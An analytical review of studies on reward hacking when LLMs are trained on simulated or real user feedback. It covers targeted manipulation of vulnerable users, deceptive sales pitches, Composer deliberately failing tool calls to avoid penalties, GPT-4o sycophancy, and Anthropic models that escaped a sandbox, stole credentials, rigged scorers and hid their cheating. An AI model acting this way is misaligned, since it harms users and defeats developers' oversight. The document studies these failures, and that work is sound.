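The sales result is weak because, on 1,024 test products, an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is only about three more deceptive pitches. When GPT-4o judged the untrained model's pitches three times, the share it flagged ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than the increase after training. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 and the repeated judgements were consistent. With Llama, the same training reduced the number of flagged posts.

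The results also depended on the kind of simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas that listed only facts such as age, education and income. Deceptive marketing and populist language still increased, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that competition can increase harmful content is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single figure in the summary. The evidence for this general claim is at grade 3 because the model that judged the harms was not used in training.

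### What each outcome counted

El and Zou's simulation ends when the shopper chooses, so the shopper never learns whether the sales pitch was accurate. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A shopper who wants silicone might choose that pitch. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the customer learns whether the product meets their requirement before giving the feedback used in training.

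The sales task also offers few ways to earn reward by being honest. Both pitches describe the same product, so only the wording can affect the choice. The shopper must choose one, so a misleading pitch cannot lose the sale by making the shopper suspicious of both. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, customers can leave without buying, so the chatbot can earn a good rating by admitting that nothing in the shop is suitable.

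A sale also measures the seller's immediate interest, while a rating after delivery comes closer to the buyer's interest. Suppose an accurate pitch sells a product to 50 out of 100 shoppers, and all 50 buyers keep it. An exaggerated pitch sells it to 56, but 12 return it. The exaggerated pitch earns more reward than the accurate one if the reward counts sales (56 to 50), but less if it counts products kept (44 to 50).

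A comparison within Liang and colleagues' study supports this explanation. Their immediate and hindsight feedback came from the same simulated shop, but customers gave the immediate feedback before they learned the outcome, just as El and Zou's shoppers chose before they could check any claims. Training on the immediate feedback made the chatbot more deceptive, so timing mattered even when both kinds of feedback were simulated. The two studies also differ in their models, training methods and measures of deception, so comparing them cannot show how much of the contrast between their results comes from timing alone.

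### A reliable check with a predictable customer

Some simulated outcomes can be checked by a program, without relying on anyone's opinion. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on generated tasks such as changing a reservation or processing a return. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and a program compared the final state of a database with the correct state. The agent succeeded only if the two matched, apart from technical details such as timestamps.

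The program also measures partial progress by counting the rows that appear in only one of the two databases:

progress = 1 − (rows that differ now)/(rows that differed at the start)

Suppose a task requires the agent to cancel a booking and add a refund. The booking's old and new versions count as two differing rows, and the missing refund counts as a third. Once the agent cancels the booking, only the refund row still differs, so progress is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If a later action damages the database, training subtracts the lost progress from that action's weight in GRPO. Training also penalizes attempts to break a company rule. Actions that increase progress get no extra weight, so the agent cannot benefit from making partial progress on tasks it never finishes.

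The agent cannot change the database by charming the customer, but it still needs information from them. Zeng and colleagues describe a risk they call user-simulator hacking, in which the agent learns phrases that get a particular simulator to give extra hints or unusually helpful replies. The agent can then earn more reward without getting better at serving other customers.

They tested this by changing the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. An agent trained with the simulator at 0.1, where it usually gives the most predictable reply, earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than one trained at 1.0. But its performance on τ²-Bench, a separate set of customer-service tasks, deteriorated, while the agent trained at 1.0 maintained its performance.

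The evidence of gaming is that reward rose while benchmark performance fell. Higher reward alone would not be enough, since predictable customers are easier to serve. The experiment is grade 4 because the researchers deliberately made the simulator easier to exploit and measured the result on other tasks. It does not establish that the agent learned to extract hints, because the agent may just have overfitted to one style of customer.

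When the agent reached the correct database state in training, it really had completed the task, so this failure was not a false positive. The problem was that the simulated customer helped the agent get there. Improving the database check would not have solved that.

Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their main training runs, which lasted 1,000 steps and had no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on τ²-Bench from 62.7% to 79.5%. The same base model reached 77.5% when trained only to imitate 20,000 successful conversations, so most of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning against a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulated the customer in these benchmark tests, so the results don't show how well the agents would do with another simulator or with people.

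A higher temperature is also a limited defence, because it makes one model's replies more varied but may not produce the habits of customers that the model rarely imitates. Zhou and colleagues' participants, for example, often sent very short messages and left out details that simulated customers volunteered.

### Whether improvements reach real people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how a simulator's realism affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

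The reward came from two model judges, not from the simulated users. Each judge read the conversation and a description of what the user wanted, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10. The table shows the judges' average scores, multiplied by ten, when the researchers paired the trained assistants with different simulators.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
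|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer conversations, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points when tested with that simulator, but only about 12 with the others. Testing only with the training simulator would have made the two trained assistants look equally good.

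The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. At each turn, participants saw a reply from each assistant and chose the better one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply and lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
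| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator therefore brought no detectable benefit to these users, despite the large rise in reward. Unrealistic simulated users are probably only part of the reason. Even with the more realistic simulators, the judges scored the role-play-trained assistant about 12 points higher than the untrained one. The same judges had supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned habits that they overrated. Suh and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the simulator.

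Making the role-playing simulator more realistic improved results on WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users that the researchers scored with three other model judges. The assistant trained with the basic version won 55.4% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding instructions for different personalities raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%. Unlike the study with people, WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as that simulator's training data, although the researchers kept the two sets separate.

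A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Using newer and larger models to role-play users brought no statistically significant improvement. A more capable language model may write more fluently without sounding more like real chatbot users.

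El and Zou found that the gains from simulation carried over to real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in simulation. But these choices measured the pitch's appeal, and participants never learned whether its claims were true. The similar rates suggest that the simulated shoppers judged persuasiveness realistically. If a trained model persuades partly by making false claims, a more realistic simulator would help it find false claims that also work on people.

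Even a simulator based on real conversations can become unreliable during training. Suh and colleagues warn that as the assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations absent from the simulator's data, where the simulated user's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit them. They propose starting simulations partway through real conversations and continuing them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant might then never learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. Another option is to retrain the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant, but this requires some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

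## Training experiments with user feedback

Thumbs-up ratings are free for the developer and come from the people the product is meant to serve. However, users often reveal their worries and habits in conversation, which gives the model information about them that it lacks about paid annotators. A model trained on user ratings can therefore learn to game the feedback of one kind of user while treating everyone else properly.

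Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the main controlled study of this risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on simulated ratings in four environments.

| Environment | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
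| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

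### How the simulated users gave feedback

Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot answered users in situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced about 128,000 of them.
2. A second language model predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the second model gave an 8 a probability of 70% and a 4 a probability of 30%, the reward was 6.8.
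3. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) made the thumbs-up replies more probable and the thumbs-down replies less probable.

KTO suits this kind of data because, unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

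A line in the rating model's prompt made a user gameable. In conversations about overspending, for example, the prompt described gameable users as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and other users as wanting to be told not to. The users' background notes also described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent.

Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, with some exceptions in action-advice. When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In most environments, GPT-4o-mini scored the harm separately from the ratings. In action-advice, the researchers counted how often users took the harmful step.

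The study is at grade 4 because the researchers planted the exploits, in some cases in ways that favored manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers told the chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. In action-advice, the harmful choice was always enjoyable. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would.

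### Two gameable users in a hundred

The researchers then mixed gameable users with ordinary ones in therapy-talk. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

The targeting could be narrow enough to depend on one detail in the notes about a user. In two otherwise identical conversations with a model trained with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The model tells him to take the drug when the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urges him not to when they describe him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family.

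The arithmetic below shows why training favours targeting. The ratings are invented.

| What the model does | Rating from 98 ordinary users | Rating from 2 gameable users | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 8 | 2 | 7.88 | 0% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful behaviour | 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 100% |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | 2% |

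Targeting gameable users produces the highest average rating, 0.14 points above sound advice, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. The average rate of harm rises by 2 percentage points, even though every gameable user receives a harmful reply. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from a gameable user.

Training can give those two users far more weight than they have in the average rating. The published algorithm keeps the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, about six in every hundred, as positive examples. If the two gameable users give the highest ratings, as in the last row of the table, they supply about a third of those examples.

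Standard safety tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. These tests use tasks such as answering quiz questions and finishing sentences, which contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so the measured rate of harm may be zero instead of 2%.

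A model can learn to target gameable users from cues that don't look suspicious. In follow-up runs, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers varied how the model could tell the two groups apart. In one run, the users' notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the gameable group faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Removing words such as "gullible" from user profiles would therefore offer little protection.

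### Defences that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But the models looked safer on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the defence had worked.

The second defence used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions:

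- a simple question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully
- a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed
- the simple question again, with the removed conversations used as negative examples

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. Combining the scoring version with negative examples did not add their benefits together.

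In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge detected most of the harm. The conversations it let through were much milder than the model's usual replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from these borderline cases. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often missed subtle steering, so manipulative conversations stayed in the training data.

In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge had access to the failed tool calls and was instructed that hiding errors was deceptive. The new behaviour may also be harder to discover in real use, because travellers without a ticket will eventually find out, while those who have decided to stay at home may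 never suspect anything.

Reading the model's reasoning was not an easy solution either. When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning. The evidence is a set of selected examples, and the prompt pressed the model to keep justifying its goals, so the examples don't establish how the model reasons without that pressure.

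### Related evidence from newer models

A limited search found no replication of these training experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest extension, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated ordinary and biased users and trained an assistant on the resulting conversations and feedback. They report that 10% biased users was enough to make the assistant less honest. Their main tests compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked plainly. Such tests may detect damage that Williams and colleagues' sycophancy and toxicity tests did not.

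In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models a hidden sales goal, without training them on feedback, and checked whether the models used customers' vulnerabilities to pursue it. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

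To isolate the targeting of vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues compared each one with a customer who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the sales goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers under financial strain than for their matched customers, and by 6.7 points more for customers in emotional distress. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two vulnerabilities, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the sales goal.

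These results show that many recent models can already tailor pressure to a vulnerable customer, so training on user feedback would only need to reward this skill rather than teach it from scratch. The experiment also helps explain why filtering is difficult. Language models used as judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling exploitative sales pressure from other sales pressure. Specially trained detectors reached 79%, but did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data.

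### Users who manipulate the signal

Users can also corrupt the reward on purpose by voting for content they want the model to repeat to everyone. The model is then rewarded for false or unsafe content even if it never influences anyone's judgement.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by a user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce the content the attacker wants, and votes for that content when it appears. The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The middle column gives results on questions that offered one sound answer and one planted answer.

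| Planted content | Planted answer chosen | Planted content in open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after training | 60% after training |

The open-ended results matter more, because real users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between a true statement and a planted one. False facts rarely carried over to open-ended replies. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, only 16% of these replies contained the planted content. Insecure code carried over much more easily. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it replace a fact.

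The attack was also weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although they call the attack's effects comparable to those with KTO.

A large service is unlikely to let one person supply a tenth of its feedback, so the tests that diluted the attacker's votes are more informative. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's votes all pushing in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. The attack's success therefore depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

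### Noise in ordinary feedback

Most misleading feedback probably involves no manipulation by the user or the model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the feedback people give during a conversation, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" They used two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from people who were mostly trying out and comparing models.

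This feedback was hard to find. In conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained it. These errors are random noise if they are unrelated to the quality of the replies.

In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests that it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training. Unlike random noise, this praise could train a model to answer such requests, even if the users had no plan to influence later versions.

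The researchers also used KTO to train two models towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. GPT-4 scored the resulting models on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. WildBench has longer and harder questions than the other benchmark.

| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
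| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Mistral-7B improved, especially with WildChat, while Vicuna-7B gained almost nothing and got worse on the harder benchmark. Mistral-7B did far better when it was trained without the feedback, on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen WildChat prompts, scoring 56.2 on WildBench. The experiment is at grade 3, but neither benchmark was designed to detect manipulation. It shows that user feedback can be a poor training signal, but it doesn't show that the models learned to game it.

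### What simulated users leave uncertain

Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues suggest that some might because they like having their views confirmed, or because of the delayed consequences and hidden actions discussed earlier. The 2% result means that this group need not be large. But the simulated users in that group consistently wanted harmful replies because their prompts told them to, whereas a real person might welcome encouragement to gamble one day and resent it the next.

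Real feedback also depends on which users leave ratings. If gameable users made up 2% of all users and rated 20% of their conversations, while everyone else rated 2%, gameable users would supply about 17% of all ratings. If they rated less often than others, their share would fall below 2%. The simulation gave every conversation a rating, so it can't show which case is more realistic.

The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, too short for a user to discover a false booking and complain. Later complaints might discourage lying, as hindsight did in the simulated shop described earlier. Longer relationships could also give a model more chances to learn a user's weaknesses or change what the user wants. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

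The evidence from real people is indirect. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model better at misleading paid evaluators it knew nothing about. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to game because they reveal more about themselves. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, though they do not show that the training was the cause. A direct test would require repeatedly deploying a model that might learn to manipulate the people rating it. Williams and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost and possible ethical problems.

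## Reports from production training and tests of finished models

When a company trains a model on its own products, the users are real and the model is often far larger than those in the experiments above. But the company chooses what to publish, can describe only the gaming it noticed, and rarely trains a second model without the suspect reward for comparison. Meta is a partial exception to these limits.

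### Training a chatbot to earn heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to receive more heart emojis, which users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers first trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies to predict the chance of a heart.

They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Real users, assigned at random, sent each copy at least a million prompts.

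| Weight on P[Love] | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye unprompted. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each further message. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

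The goodbyes can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If replies containing "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, not the observed 28%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart counts don't show whether those users wanted a warmer tone or whether it was a friendlier version of the same exploit.

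The 95% interval for the 28% rise is about 19% to 37%, well above zero. The interval for the smaller rise is about 1% to 19%, but this assumes that every prompt is independent. One user can send many prompts, so the true interval is probably wider.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from the same reward model that supplied the helpfulness reward during training. It isn't an independent measure, and a percentage change in it doesn't show how much helpfulness changed. The study raised the optimisation pressure in steps, as grade 4 requires, but it had no measure besides the training rewards of whether the chatbot served its users better or worse.

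### Why a 0.95 correlation gave no warning

Han and colleagues had backtested P[Love] on ten versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had recorded when it tested those versions on users. But Meta had not directly optimised any of the ten versions for hearts.

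Suppose P[Love] scores replies out of 100 and gives any reply with a goodbye 50 points too many. If the ten versions say goodbye in 0.6% to 0.8% of replies, the error adds 0.3 to 0.4 points to each version's average. Because all ten averages rise by nearly the same amount, the correlation barely changes. A model that learns to say goodbye in 20% of its replies would gain 10 points on average from the same error. The backtest could not reveal the error because none of the ten versions said goodbye often enough to gain much from it.

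Like any backtest on users' reactions, this backtest treated their approval as the goal. In the live trial, hearts rose in the order that P[Love] predicted. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. That correlation also comes from behavior before training made hearts the target, and the paper's summary of the live trial lists hearts but not return visits.

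The researchers tried several weights to limit the gaming and favoured the moderate one. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

### Code edits and the option of not trying

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours, in which the company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result.

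Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

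The same incentive could produce both behaviors. Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one the user rejects, and has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded example or a question earns 0. Not trying therefore earns more whenever the chance of success is below half, as it is on the tasks where users most need help.

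Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. The second was harder to fix because Composer should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Cursor changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised, but has not said what it changed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Their two cases give this little support. They caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they don't say how they found the broken calls. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but their reactions could not lower the reward because Cursor discarded those examples.

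Shortcuts can also be exposed without real users. Helff and colleagues used a second checker, and Khalifa and colleagues compared files. Real users help most when a fault shows quickly. Composer's feedback arrives within about an hour of an edit, which is soon enough to catch a program that crashes but not a security hole that nobody notices for months.

Cursor also reports that in a live comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The figures are encouraging, but the company doesn't say whether the same measures were used in the reward.

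### The GPT-4o rollback

Users exposed a case of gaming at OpenAI, but only after the company had released the model to everyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

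*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change in them could reverse which reply training favors. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal carries 40% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.78. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75.

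OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly good results. Its automated tests found no problem, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward, so the trial was not an independent measure. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their impressions were more independent than the user trial, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive.

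The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI has not published a training run without it. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

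### Training on production tasks with known exploits

For verifiers, the most relevant reports come from Anthropic, which has done experimental training runs on the environments (tasks with their graders) that it uses in production. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarises the first of these studies, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). A model that learned to game the reward in coding environments went on to behave badly elsewhere, and in some evaluations it pretended to share its developers' aims or behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

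In the second, larger study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be gameable. The model learned to game them. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made such attacks.

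The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader. It pursued reward within a task, but the researchers found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research. Standard alignment tests would therefore have had trouble detecting the problem.

The study compares the model with its own starting point, a control that most production reports lack. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of gaming from the effect of so much additional reinforcement learning. A third model, trained for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, would separate the two. The researchers chose the environments because they could be gamed, so the study shows what unchecked gaming could lead to, not how often it happens in normal training. They call it a plausible proxy for a training run in which Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent gaming, and only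 tentatively connect it with the real security incidents of 2026.

### What developers disclose about newer models

Developers usually publish a system card, a long document on a model's testing, when they announce the model. The alignment tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) include investigations of reward hacking. A later card covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to make generally available.

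*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other kind of misbehaviour. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model twice altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In another case, it had a near-perfect answer that it had obviously obtained by cheating, reasoned about how to avoid detection, and submitted a less suspicious answer instead. These are only a few cases, reported second-hand, but the last one shows why counting obvious cheating may understate the problem.

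Training can also make cheating harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of gaming. If the reward depends on that reasoning, a model can learn to keep cheating but leave out the incriminating thoughts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several errors of this kind that Anthropic has disclosed. One exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has shown that these models learned to hide anything as a result, but innocent-looking reasoning is now weaker evidence that they behaved honestly.

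Anthropic later wrote, in its assessment of security incidents involving its models, that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. These admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate such failures, but they don't include the share of rewarded responses in a training run that were gamed.

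### Shortcuts in realistic office tasks

Outsiders can't inspect a company's training, but they can test the finished model. No reward signal updates the model during such a test, so if it cheats, it already had a tendency to do so, possibly from training.

Thaman's benchmark gives 13 models access to a command line and files for multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or fitting a predictive model. It then searches the record of each run for exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it discovered a folder of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the submission checker never opened the required predictive model, so it made up the accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

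The most informative result comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's post-training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of trials and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

R1-Zero may have learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. But the gap may equally exist because V3 learned from worked examples to follow instructions in the expected way, and R1-Zero had no such training. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. His breakdown by type of task adds little, because he ran only ten instances of each type. Even if all six steps of each instance count as separate trials, one exploit in 60 would be a rate of 1.7%, yet the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they can't come from plain counts in a sample of that size. The overall gap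 is large enough to remain credible despite these doubts.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases specification gaming. Among the frontier models tested, Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest.

Exploit rates also depend on the test environment. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before. When he made the honest solution harder without changing the available exploits, the rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. A rate near zero on one set of tasks may therefore not hold on harder ones.

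### When is a shortcut cheating?

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents small prediction problems with a shortcut hidden in the data, and their judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

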